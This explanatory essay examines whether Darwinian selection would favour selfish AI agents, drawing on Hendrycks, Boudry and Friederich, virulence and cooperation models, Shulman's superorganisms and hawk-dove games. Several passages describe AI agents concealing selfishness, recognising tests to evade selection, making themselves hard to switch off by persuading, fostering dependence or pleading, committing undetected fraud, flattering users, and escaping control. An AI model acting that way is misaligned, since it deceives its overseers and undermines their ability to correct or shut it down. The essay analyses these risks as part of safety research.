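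Deception is harder to classify. An agent that understood how people choose which AIs to keep might hide its selfishness so that they keep it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent would do this, but object that this doesn't explain how it became selfish in the first place. They argue that selection could be the cause only if selfishness built up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. They accept that a model that acquired a hidden goal in training could still be dangerous, but say it would not be a product of Darwinian evolution.

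Boudry thinks that selection is the proven mechanism and that instrumental convergence is weak and speculative. A blog reader compared a trained AI to a child who is punished for taking cookies and learns to take them when nobody is looking. Boudry answered that evolution had already made the child want cookies, whereas an AI has no such desires unless somebody programs or breeds them in. The reader replied that the machine that performs best at a complicated task, such as making an economy grow, will be one that really wants the result, so training for performance will tend to produce wants. They disagree about whether training can give an AI desires, as evolution gave them to the child. That question is about how goals form inside one system, so it can't be settled by counting copies. Boudry also has separate doubts about selection. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues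 that evolving by some form of selection doesn't by itself make AIs selfish or dangerous, because everything depends on the selection pressures.

### How much harm pays

A parasite that ruins its host quickly may lose the means to spread. Biologists have studied this problem for infectious diseases, where they call the harm virulence. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, measure a parasite's fitness by the number of new infections that one infected host causes. This is the rate of new infections multiplied by the average length of an infection, or equivalently divided by the rate at which infections end:

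$$R(a)=\frac{\beta(a)\,S}{m+a}$$

Here $a$ is the rate at which infections end because the parasite harms the host, usually by killing it, and $m$ is the rate at which they end for other reasons, such as recovery. $S$ is the density of uninfected hosts, and $\beta(a)$ is the transmission rate, which may depend on how harmful the parasite is.

If harm does nothing for transmission, the best $a$ is zero. This was the older view, usually credited to the pathologist Theobald Smith, that parasites evolve to become harmless. If transmission rises in direct proportion to harm, $R$ keeps growing as $a$ grows, and the most harmful parasite wins. In between are cases where extra harm buys less and less extra transmission. If $\beta$ grows as the square root of $a$, then $R$ is greatest where

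$$\frac{m+a}{2\sqrt a}-\sqrt a=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=m$$

Suppose infections otherwise end at a rate of 0.1 a day, so they last ten days on average. The most successful parasite then also has a harm rate of 0.1 a day, which cuts the average to five days. It causes 74% more new infections than a parasite ten times milder or ten times harsher.

Biologists call this outcome intermediate virulence, but the harm can still be severe. When $a$ equals $m$, harm ends half of all infections, so a parasite whose harm is lethal would kill half its hosts. More generally, if transmission grows as $a^k$ with $k$ between 0 and 1, a parasite following the best strategy loses a fraction $k$ of its hosts to the harm.

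For an AI agent, an infection might end when the user uninstalls the agent. Imagine an agent that spreads by messaging its user's contacts, which brings in new users but annoys the current one. If users otherwise leave at a rate of 10% a month and the square-root rule holds, the most successful version annoys its users enough to drive away a further 10% a month. If a security company then removes copies at random, raising $m$ to 40%, the agent can spread only half as well at best. But the most successful version now drives users away four times as fast, because it has less time to exploit each one. If the company instead removes three copies for every user the messages drive away, the most successful version drives users away at a quarter of the original rate. Defences therefore favour milder parasites if they remove more harmful copies faster, and harsher ones if they remove copies regardless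 of harm.

There is less evidence for the trade-off in real diseases than the idea's influence suggests. Cressler and colleagues call direct demonstrations surprisingly uncommon, and few experiments measure the quantities in the equation. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* (Kun, Hubai and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of nine studies in which the link between transmission and virulence had roughly the required shape but was not statistically significant. The classic supporting case is the myxoma virus, which people released in Australia to control rabbits. It killed almost all of them at first and then became less deadly on average, although very virulent strains still circulate. HIV became milder in Uganda, stayed the same in Switzerland and became more virulent in the Netherlands.

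The limit on harm also disappears if the damage doesn't end the infection. Kun and colleagues give this as one reason nobody can predict whether COVID-19 will become milder, since deaths from it come too late to shorten the infectious period. One of Boudry's readers had cited COVID-19 to argue that an AI closely tied to humans would evolve to harm them less. But a companion chatbot that isolates its user from friends may even keep that user for longer. The harm would then lower the rate at which users leave, and nothing in the equation would limit the harm.

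Protecting hosts from the symptoms can have a similar effect. Farmers vaccinated chickens against Marek's disease, a herpesvirus infection, with a vaccine that prevents illness but not transmission. Strains that would once have killed their hosts too quickly to spread could then pass between vaccinated birds, and unvaccinated birds died faster. Likewise, if a bank refunded everything a fraudulent agent stole but didn't block the agent, the customer might have no reason to get rid of it.

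Competition between parasites in the same host also favours harming the host. If ten agents draw on the same user's attention, one that takes less mostly leaves more for the other nine, and the user may still give up on all ten.

### Copied with the host, or caught from a stranger

Biologists call the spread of a parasite from parent to offspring vertical transmission, and spread between hosts that needn't be related horizontal transmission. A parasite that spreads only vertically depends on its host living long enough to reproduce. Similarly, a malicious instruction in an agent's memory might make the agent slower. If the instruction spreads only when somebody copies the agent, it spreads most when it slows the agent very little, because people don't copy bad agents. If it can also spread through messages to unrelated agents, it can keep spreading even if it ruins each agent it reaches.

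Experiments with living parasites mostly agree. Cressler and colleagues report that virulence fell when researchers increased the share of vertical transmission and rose when they increased the horizontal share. *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* also reports that the hosts evolved greater resistance. In another experiment, harsh parasites that spread horizontally dominated when hosts mixed freely, while mild, vertically transmitted ones dominated when hosts mixed mainly with their neighbours. On this evidence, letting every agent message every other agent would favour more harmful parasites than keeping agents in small groups would.

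Most parasites that pass to offspring can also spread horizontally. Models still generally predict that adding vertical transmission makes parasites milder. As more hosts become infected, fewer remain to catch the parasite, so inheritance accounts for more of its spread. Harsh parasites do best early on, when uninfected hosts are plentiful, as they would be just after a new kind of agent came into wide use.

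The rule that vertical transmission (from parent to offspring) favours milder parasites can fail when hosts evolve defences. *Virulence and Vertically Transmitted Pathogens* compares two earlier models. Vertical transmission can favour more harmful parasites in the model where immune defences burden hosts only during infection, but it favours milder ones in the model where the burden is constant. In the paper's own model, where defences burden only sick hosts and crowding limits host numbers even without the parasite, vertical transmission can again increase harm. The AI equivalent would be the difference between a security scan that runs constantly and one that starts only after something has gone wrong.

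A parasite can also escape the penalty for harming its host if it survives elsewhere. A malicious instruction in a public code repository stays there after every agent that used it has shut down. Most models predict that parasites that survive longer outside their hosts will be more harmful. Among 16 human respiratory pathogens, those that survive longer outside the body, such as the ones that cause smallpox and tuberculosis, tended to be deadlier, but the reverse was true among 16 viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*.

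Inheritance protects the host only when parasite and host are copied together. An instruction stored in another agent's memory is copied along with that agent. But copying a chatbot that lives off a person doesn't copy the person, so each new user is a new and usually unrelated host.

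## The argument that selection favours selfish AI agents

A harmful agent can spread among unrelated hosts, but that doesn't mean selection would favour harmful agents in general. The best-known argument that it would comes from Hendrycks's 2023 paper. Hendrycks's lecture slides later set it out in three steps. With their starting assumption added, it runs:

1. AI systems vary, inherit traits from earlier systems and spread at different rates, so natural selection acts on them.
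2. Competition between companies and between states makes selection strong relative to deliberate design.
3. Selection favours selfish agents over altruistic ones.
4. Therefore, the most influential AI agents will be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly. An AI that helps other AIs but not people counts as selfish, because similar AIs share much of the information that selection spreads. His conclusion could therefore be true even if AIs cooperated a great deal with each other. The conclusion is also about influence, so it would be true if selfish agents held most of the power, even if they were a minority.

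For the first premise, Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation to AI. He expects variety because armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI, and because a group of different models usually makes better predictions than one model. Developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked last time, so inheritance doesn't require copying a whole system. People will also adopt cheap, accurate agents more readily than poor ones.

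This is the least controversial premise, but it doesn't imply much. Hendrycks points out that car designs, languages and musical genres meet the same conditions. They don't threaten anyone, because they aren't agents, can't exist without people or don't compete with people. Hendrycks says that once we accept that selection acts on AI, the only remaining question is how intense it will be. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second and third premises.

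### Why competition might overwhelm design

Hendrycks expects many developers to customise many AI agents. He thinks it highly improbable that one trustworthy laboratory will discover how to build human-level AI and sell it so cheaply that nobody else bothers to compete, which would let its researchers' intentions shape nearly every AI in the world. A company whose AI has written successful adverts for a year will stop checking them. It may then give the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same will lose business to those that do.

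States face a harsher version of the choice. In one of Hendrycks's examples, military leaders believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, while refusing means certain defeat. If they consider defeat as bad as losing control, they will take the risk. People in neutral countries, who might survive either side's victory but not a loss of control, have no say in the decision.

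The history of AI offers some evidence that developers give up control for performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its strategy wasn't written down for people to read. Large language models had abilities that their developers hadn't expected. But deep learning spread because it was much more useful to the people who adopted it. Its success shows that they will accept systems they don't understand, but not that they will accept systems that harm them.

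Hendrycks doesn't think it helps to distinguish artificial from natural selection here, because people nominally in charge often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. Boudry and Friederich disagree, arguing that AI development is much more like breeding than natural selection.

According to Hendrycks, anyone who thinks selection will be weak has to argue that AIs will adapt slowly, come in few varieties and compete little. But even strong selection can fail to change a population if people counteract it enough. In the earlier example of deceptive agents with a 20% copying advantage, retraining more than one in six of them each round was enough to eliminate them. Supporting the second premise therefore requires estimating both how strongly AIs will compete and how much people will correct them.

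### Why selfish agents might spread

Hendrycks first supports the third premise with examples from animals. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would soon disappear. Cuckoos leave their eggs for other birds to raise and spend the time they save on finding food and laying more eggs.

The argument about AI itself starts from the constraints placed on agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The two agents will behave identically most of the time, but only the second can commit an undetectable crime when that would help. In TIME, Hendrycks makes the same point about businesses that steal trade secrets or deceive regulators when this is lucrative and hard to detect.

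If honest work earns $10 a job, and one job in a hundred offers a chance to make another $200 by fraud, an agent that always takes the chance and never gets caught averages $12 a job, 20% more than an honest agent. If getting caught costs $10,000, the fraud pays only when the chance of detection is below 2%, so an agent that misjudges that chance may do worse than one that never considers fraud.

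Having fewer options can also be an advantage if customers can see it. Customers who could verify that an agent never cheats might pay more than $2 extra per job for it, and the constrained agent would then earn more. But customers usually can't read a company's system prompts, so Hendrycks's version is often more realistic. His argument is even stronger when the fraud hurts someone other than the customer, because the customer then has little reason to pay for honesty.

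Hendrycks also argues that being hard to switch off raises an agent's fitness, because people will more often deactivate an agent that is easy to remove than one that runs much of an office. An agent might make itself hard to switch off by persuading its operators that an off-switch makes it unreliable, by making them depend on it for their basic needs, or by pleading with them not to shut it down.

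If users remove 10% of the easy-to-remove agent's copies each month and 2% of the difficult one's, a copy of the easy agent lasts ten months on average and a copy of the difficult one lasts fifty. With equal monthly copying rates, each copy of the difficult agent leaves five times as many new copies over its lifetime. However, people who have heard how hard it is to remove may not install it. If it is copied less than a fifth as often as the easy agent, the easy agent leaves more copies.

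Another of Hendrycks's examples shows the limits of this advantage. Microsoft stopped users from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, and some websites required it. People still moved to better browsers, and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022. Being hard to remove can keep an inferior product in use for years, but not indefinitely.

People can try to select against selfish traits, but they can only select on what they observe. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, so the cars passed without being clean. Hendrycks expects AIs that can recognise a test to escape selection in the same way.

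Hendrycks concedes that selfishness need not lead to power-seeking or self-preservation. An agent that divides its resources among many offspring may leave more copies than one that hoards its resources, and an agent may sacrifice itself for its relatives. So the third premise, even if true, doesn't imply that individual agents will seek power.

### Five routes to cooperation

Evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation, so the third premise depends on whether the conditions that produced it will hold for AI. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, defines a cooperator as someone who pays a cost $c$ so that another individual receives a benefit $b$. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. If $i$ of the $N$ individuals in a population are cooperators, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, their payoffs are

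$$f_C=\frac{b\,(i-1)}{N-1}-c,\qquad f_D=\frac{b\,i}{N-1}$$

Suppose helping costs an agent $1 of computing time and saves the recipient $4. In a population of 50 cooperators and 50 defectors, each cooperator ends up with $0.98 and each defector with $2.02. Defectors therefore multiply faster, although this makes the population poorer. The average payoff is $3 when everyone cooperates and zero when nobody does. Fisher's theorem that average fitness can't fall doesn't apply, because each type's fitness depends on how common cooperators are.

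Nowak gives five ways for cooperation to evolve despite this, each with a condition on costs and benefits. The last column applies each condition to the example, where $b/c=4$.

| Route | Condition | Requirement when help costs $1 and brings $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship: individuals help relatives | $r > c/b$, where $r$ is relatedness | Relatedness above 1/4: brothers (1/2) qualify, cousins (1/8) don't |
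| Direct reciprocity: the same two individuals meet repeatedly | $w > c/b$, where $w$ is the chance of another meeting | More than a 25% chance of meeting again |
| Reputation: individuals help those known to help | $q > c/b$, where $q$ is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | More than a 25% chance of knowing it |
| Networks: individuals deal only with their neighbours | $b/c > k$, where $k$ is the average number of neighbours | Fewer than four neighbours on average |
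| Group competition: groups of cooperators grow and split faster | $b/c > 1+n/m$, where $n$ is the maximum group size and $m$ the number of groups | At least seven groups if each holds up to 20 |

The condition for direct reciprocity comes from comparing tit-for-tat with constant defection. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. If the chance of another round is 90%, the average relationship lasts ten rounds, so two tit-for-tat agents earn $30 each. A defector that meets one of them gets $4 in the first round and nothing after that. More generally, if the chance of another round is $w$, a tit-for-tat agent earns $3/(1-w)$ dollars with its own kind, which is more than $4 whenever $w$ is above one quarter.

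Under this condition, cooperation can resist defectors once it is common, but it may not get started. In this example, a single tit-for-tat player has a better-than-chance prospect of taking over a population of defectors only if the chance of another round is above 50%. One accidental defection can also set off a long series of retaliations. A more generous version of tit-for-tat forgives some defections, and under Nowak's formula it would forgive three in four here.

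The network rule has a different weakness. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, report that experiments with people seem to confirm the rule but not the usual explanation for it. In the models, individuals imitate their more successful neighbours, which people in the experiments didn't do. AI agents may fit the models better than people do, since an operator can copy the prompt of whichever agent is doing best.

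### Why the five routes might leave people out

Hendrycks thinks several of these routes could make AIs cooperate with one another but not with people. Kinship wouldn't lead an agent to help a person, because doing so doesn't spread the agent's own information. Humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and Hendrycks notes that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. The paper states the kinship condition backwards, but the argument works with the correct version. If relatedness is zero, kinship doesn't favour helping a person, however large the benefit to them.

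Reciprocity requires people to have something to offer. If helping a person costs an agent $1 and the person's help in return is worth $4 to the agent, cooperation can last when the chance of another meeting is above 25%. If the person's help is worth only $1.05, the chance has to be above 95%, and if it is worth less than $1, no chance is high enough. Hendrycks expects this last case to apply to AIs that are far more capable than people, and points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. An agent also gains little from a good reputation among people who can't do anything for it.

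This argument covers people's skills but leaves out their property. Someone whom an agent outperforms at everything may still own the computer it runs on. In Hanson's growth model, people live well on their capital after their wages collapse. The agents would then have a reason to please their owners as long as ownership is secure. Hendrycks considers rewards, punishments and institutions more promising than the other mechanisms, but expects agents to evolve ways around them eventually.

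An agent that cheats people might also get a bad reputation among other AIs. This could protect people if AIs took the cheating as a warning that the agent would cheat them too. But AIs may be able to distinguish agents that cheat only people from those that would also cheat AIs, just as most people will do business with a butcher even though he kills cows.

Competition between groups protects people only while they make their group more successful. A company of people and AIs may beat a company of AIs alone today, but Hendrycks expects AIs to do better without people eventually. Group competition can also worsen relations between groups. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but attack other troops without mercy.

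Hendrycks doesn't discuss networks, and they wouldn't obviously help people either, because the model depends on clusters of individuals that share a strategy and help one another. The people around an agent don't run its code, so helping them doesn't build a cluster of similar agents.

AIs might still treat people well because they had worked out that doing so is right. Hendrycks replies that this would happen only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs that know them will act on them. A very powerful AI that accepted utilitarianism, for example, might conclude that replacing people with happier machines would do more good.

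Hendrycks makes a good case that AIs with nothing to gain from people wouldn't evolve to help them for free. But most AI agents now help someone who pays for it and can stop paying, whereas Nowak's cooperators give their help away. Selection can therefore favour useful agents without any of the five routes. It may not favour restraint, such as not cheating a customer who would never find out. Hendrycks concludes that influential agents will have no motivation to cooperate with people. That follows only if people lose the power to pay, check and replace them, which is a stronger condition than agents taking jobs or saving money at others' expense.

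### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Cooperation is much easier to explain among copies of the same AI. Perfect copies have a relatedness of one, so under Nowak's condition selection favours helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. The earlier example of an agent that shut down so that its copies could earn more meets this condition.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how this could lead uploads like Hanson's to form superorganisms, groups of related uploads that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the idea to intelligent software in general.

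Uploads that accepted deletion would be extremely productive. People work much better at some times than at others, so an operator could save an upload in its best state, start a copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour. An operator could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best students and delete the rest. Uploads that cared about their own survival would try to escape, but members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted.

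Uploads could agree without being unusually altruistic. Some people already believe that they would survive if someone destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards this view. Someone who cares only about future copies of themselves would want those copies to care about one another, so the first upload in a lineage has a reason to train its descendants to be loyal.

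Shulman's argument that superorganisms would spread depends on the Malthusian condition. If the average worker earns $10 a day and its hardware costs $10 a day, a lineage that is 5% more productive can pay $10.50 for hardware. Rivals that depend on their wages can't match that, so they shut down. A country could ban superorganisms, but it would risk falling behind countries that allowed them.

This would remove many ordinary conflicts within the lineage. Members wouldn't steal from one another or resist replacement, and they could limit their own numbers to keep prices high. But relations with other lineages could become more dangerous. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population in retaliation. Self-interested individuals would each face a 90% chance of death if they attacked, whereas a superorganism would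 lose copies that it could replace. A population that doubles every week would recover from a 90% loss in a little over three weeks, if it could build or capture enough hardware.

The same loyalty could also help lineages keep the peace. Shulman suggests two states that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors copied from each side. Each inspector could warn the world about violations, and regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved version would keep them from taking secrets home. Enough agreements like this could produce a singleton and end Malthusian competition, though Shulman shares Bostrom's worry that a singleton could become a permanent tyranny.

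Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, objects that shared values are hard to maintain at large scale. Families and firms achieve more loyalty than nations, even though nations would gain a lot from it, especially in war. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them back into one mind. If the superorganism keeps restarting from a single master copy, it loses much of what they learned. Hanson adds that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains Shulman describes. For example, an upload could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer support itself.

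Hanson expects all the workers in some range of jobs to be copies of one intensively trained upload, and these copies would find it somewhat easier to cooperate. For AI agents, that range could be very wide, since one general-purpose model can already do many jobs. Current agents also resemble Shulman's short-lived workers, because many sessions start from the same saved weights and end when the task does. With AI agents, nobody has to find an unusually selfless person to upload.

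However, two agents that run on the same weights can have different system prompts, and people may choose which prompt to copy. A prompt that makes its agent sabotage the other can then spread at the other prompt's expense, even though the weights are equally common whichever prompt wins. Shulman's argument applies to such agents only if they value the model's lineage more than the success of their own prompt, or if someone copies and deletes whole teams together.

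### Selection pressure as a risk factor

Hammond and colleagues (2025) make a more cautious version of the case in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They treat selection pressure as one of several factors that can make groups of AI systems dangerous, and they distinguish it from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing adapts. For example, two trading programs that never change can compete, but selection acts only if someone replaces the loser with a version of the winner.

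Hammond and colleagues say that the most important selection pressure on today's most powerful systems comes from gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights step by step during training. They compare this to the development of one organism. They see the way developers, customers and regulators choose which models to use, ban or copy as more like evolution, and think these choices "could become more relevant in future". On this account, an agent can acquire a bad trait from either process or both.

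They separate dispositions, such as vengefulness or dishonesty, from capabilities, such as skill at deceiving others. Competition may favour bad dispositions when one agent's loss is another's gain. Suppose two agents compete and their developer keeps the one that ends up with more money. An agent that spends $1 to make its rival lose $2 gains $1 relative to that rival. If the developer instead compares each agent with the average of 100 rivals, making one rival lose $2 lowers that average by only two cents, so the agent loses 98 cents relative to the average. Spite therefore helps an agent get selected in small contests, but never when the developer judges each agent only on its own earnings.

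Agents may also get bad dispositions from human data. People often wrongly assume that negotiations have a fixed amount to divide, and models trained on human writing may learn the same mistake even if agents never compete with each other.

Competing agents can become more capable because each has to overcome the others' latest tricks. Hammond and colleagues cite agents that learned sophisticated tool use and coordination from a simple game of hide-and-seek, and another experiment in which an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. Both experiments changed agents through training, so they are good evidence that competition can teach an agent to exploit others, but not that people would then copy that agent more than its rivals.

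Hammond and colleagues predict less than Hendrycks does and suggest more ways to test the argument. They ask, for instance, whether agents that developers reward for beating others are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their own results, and whether the difference survives further training. They say such questions remain largely unanswered. They also propose that developers train agents in settings that reward cooperation and test them against many kinds of partner, including malicious ones. If selection is the problem, developers may find it easier to change which behaviour it favours than to stop it.

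### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) complained that Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had reached an extreme conclusion through verbal arguments alone. Evolutionary biology and economics have many mathematical models, so Cowen asked why nobody had applied one to the evolution of AI.

Cowen wanted any such model to include two facts. First, people reproduce and recommend the AIs they like, at least early on. They preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor because it was better, and Cowen doubted that many wanted a ruthless assistant. Second, people can make contracts that reward AIs for good work. Economists study such contracts as principal-agent problems, where the principal wants a job done but can't observe how hard the agent works.

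Hendrycks's paper contains a partial reply to the first point. People can choose which AIs to copy only by how useful they appear, so an AI may get better at appearing useful without becoming more useful, for example by flattering its users or leaving out inconvenient facts. Some customers may also prefer a ruthless agent if it is ruthless only to other people. Cowen allows for this when he says that the demand for ruthlessness depends on context, and asks whether finance bots will be the ones to end the world.

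Contracts have a similar limit. Cowen suggests that if AIs are indifferent to risk, people might get the best possible result from them. In the textbook solution, the agent pays the principal a fixed fee and keeps whatever else it earns. A trading agent that paid its owner $100 a day and kept the rest would have no reason to shirk. But the most successful agents would then accumulate money of their own, which could add to the worry about power-seeking. The contract would also do nothing for people the agent harmed while trading.

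These replies show that Cowen's two facts don't settle the matter in people's favour. But a model is still needed, because the dispute is about how large the opposing effects are. If useful agents outnumber flattering ones and people catch most fraud, human choice could easily outweigh the advantage of cheating. Hendrycks himself holds that the remaining question is the intensity of selection, which gives him little reason to reject Cowen's request for a model.

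Cowen also put a wider version of the challenge to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the podcast EconTalk. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* describes a later prediction market on whether Cowen would agree by October 2023 that someone had met the challenge. Formal models of selection among AIs, including Harris's, came later.

### Would rivals settle into a balance?

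A different objection accepts that AIs may be powerful and have goals of their own, but denies that they would try to destroy or subjugate people. Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, argues that powerful groups with conflicting goals usually settle into one of three relationships:

- **Mutualism.** Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and find rodents more easily.
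- **Avoidance.** People and jellyfish harm each other occasionally, but swimming away is cheaper than eradicating jellyfish. Criminal gangs also tend to divide up territory rather than fight to the end.
- **Indifference.** People pay no attention to most plankton.

Brennan-Marquez argues that greater capability doesn't necessarily change this. An AI that could destroy people with less effort could also avoid them or trade with them with less effort. People may communicate with AIs far better than they do with ants, which would make new kinds of trade possible. An AI that wanted rare orchids might search for them itself and pay people to collect them. Weaker groups can also do a lot of damage when they are desperate, which gives stronger ones a reason to leave them alone.

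But capability won't reduce every cost equally. Bees are safe partly because people have no cheaper way to pollinate so many plants. An AI that could build cheap orchid-collecting robots would have less use for people, so the benefit of trading with them could fall along with the cost of getting rid of them. Plankton are a poor comparison too, because people mostly don't want what plankton use. Brennan-Marquez accepts that human indifference has been terrible for many rainforest species. In the Malthusian condition, AIs would compete for every source of cheap energy and computing power, and people would be using some of both.

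Brennan-Marquez mostly asks what a sensible AI would choose, while Hendrycks asks which AIs will become common. If 99 agents in 100 left people alone and the other gained by taking people's resources, that one could multiply until such agents were no longer rare. A peaceful balance among AIs may not protect people either. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Stages of Survival* that if several AIs compete outside human control, people's prospects look bleak unless the AIs' concern for human survival can withstand competitive pressures as the AIs change.

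Whether to fight is also a question that a model can make more precise. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, treats it as a decision for a self-interested AI that might face shutdown, and asks when seizing power would be its rational choice. For a whole population, the standard model is the hawk-dove game, which grew out of work on animal conflict by George Price and the biologist John Maynard Smith. Two individuals want a resource worth $V$. Hawks fight for it, and the loser of a fight between hawks suffers a cost $C$. Doves share it with each other and give it up to hawks. If a share $p$ of the population are hawks, the two types do equally well when

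$$p\,\frac{V-C}{2}+(1-p)\,V=(1-p)\,\frac{V}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{V}{C}$$

If the resource is worth $10 and losing a fight costs $40, the population settles at 25% hawks. Both types then earn $3.75 per encounter, less than the $5 they would earn if everyone were a dove. This supports Brennan-Marquez's claim that conflict often stops short of total victory, although the aggressive minority never disappears.

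Hawks and doves stay in balance only if losing a fight does more harm than the resource is worth. If it does less, selection favours hawks until there are no doves left. An agent with a backup may lose only a few hours' work in a fight, and one of Shulman's superorganisms could lose most of its members and replace them within weeks. The model also assumes that both sides are equally strong and suffer equally from defeat. People can't restore themselves from a backup, so they would have far more to lose from a fight than the agents would.

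## Who controls reproduction: breeding versus uncontrolled selection

For now, people control how many AI agents of each type there are, because companies and users choose which ones to copy. In the hawk-dove game, neither type has this control over the other. Both sides in the debate distinguish human-controlled selection, which some authors call breeding or domestication, from uncontrolled selection. They disagree about how much protection human control gives and how easily people could lose that control.

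### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but think the conditions are too weak to predict selfishness. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension of the space is one respect in which a population can resemble the textbook cases of natural selection more or less closely. AI development differs from those cases in several respects:

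| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Random copying errors and recombination | Largely deliberate redesign |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, sometimes a new design from scratch |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | Developers borrow from many lineages at once |
| Selection | Nobody directs it | Companies, regulators and customers choose |

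Godfrey-Smith's framework has other dimensions, such as how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on luck. Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension. Even if the changes were random, the people choosing among them would determine which traits spread.

The other differences are less reassuring, so the case for optimism depends almost entirely on who selects. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements across lineages, because lines of descent become tangled. But bacteria also swap genes between lineages, which is partly how antibiotic resistance spreads. When agents swap parts, such as prompts or tools, selection can still act on the parts. A part that can move between unrelated agents also depends less on the survival of any one of them, and parasites that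 depend less on their host's survival tend to be more harmful. Large redesigns make the outcome harder to predict without making it safer.

### What breeders can achieve

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly meet this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Today's AI systems meet it more easily, because people decide what to build and release. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

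Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. His argument starts from Lewontin's conditions, which breeding satisfies, but its conclusion relies on how selection works in the wild, where no one selects for gentleness. Dog breeders often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from reproducing, which makes dogs meeker. If developers discard agents that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, those traits should likewise become a disadvantage.

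A domesticated system can still be dangerous. An army that kept whichever AI weapons killed most effectively would control their reproduction completely, and the weapons would become more lethal.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that commercial competition must erode safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's poor security, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics once expected competition to make it more dangerous. Regulation and liability helped in both industries.

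They concede that AI has many more uses than a reactor and its makers understand it less well. But breeders worked for millennia without understanding genes, and sometimes got bad surprises, such as poisonous potatoes.

These comparisons are most convincing where failures are visible and the seller bears the consequences. A plane crash makes the news, and a poisonous potato makes whoever eats it ill, but an agent that quietly defrauds its user's suppliers may go unnoticed. Boudry and Friederich write that everything in domesticated evolution depends on the desires of the breeders, but it also depends on what the breeders can observe. This is how the company that wants honest sales agents ends up breeding ones that exaggerate. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a similar process, in which people change a breed without planning to, by keeping the animals they like best. Much of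 the selection among AI agents probably works this way.

The reassurance no longer applies if agents start reproducing without supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". If such agents varied and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably come to strive for dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of the factory that builds them, and the winners reproduce. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that somebody would stage such a tournament deliberately, or that agents would escape by accident.

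They add that agents outside human control might not evolve blindly, since a superintelligent AI would presumably design its successors carefully rather than rely on trial and error. This is a good reason to doubt that any one lineage would drift into selfishness, but it doesn't remove selection between lineages. Firms plan their products carefully, and competition still eliminates some firms. If several lineages designed their own successors and competed for the same computers, the designs that secured the most computers would spread, whatever their designers intended.

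### Evolvable AI and the ecosystem scenario

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think people could lose control fairly soon. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry wrote a well-known book on the major transitions in evolution with John Maynard Smith. The paper defines evolvable AI as AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution".

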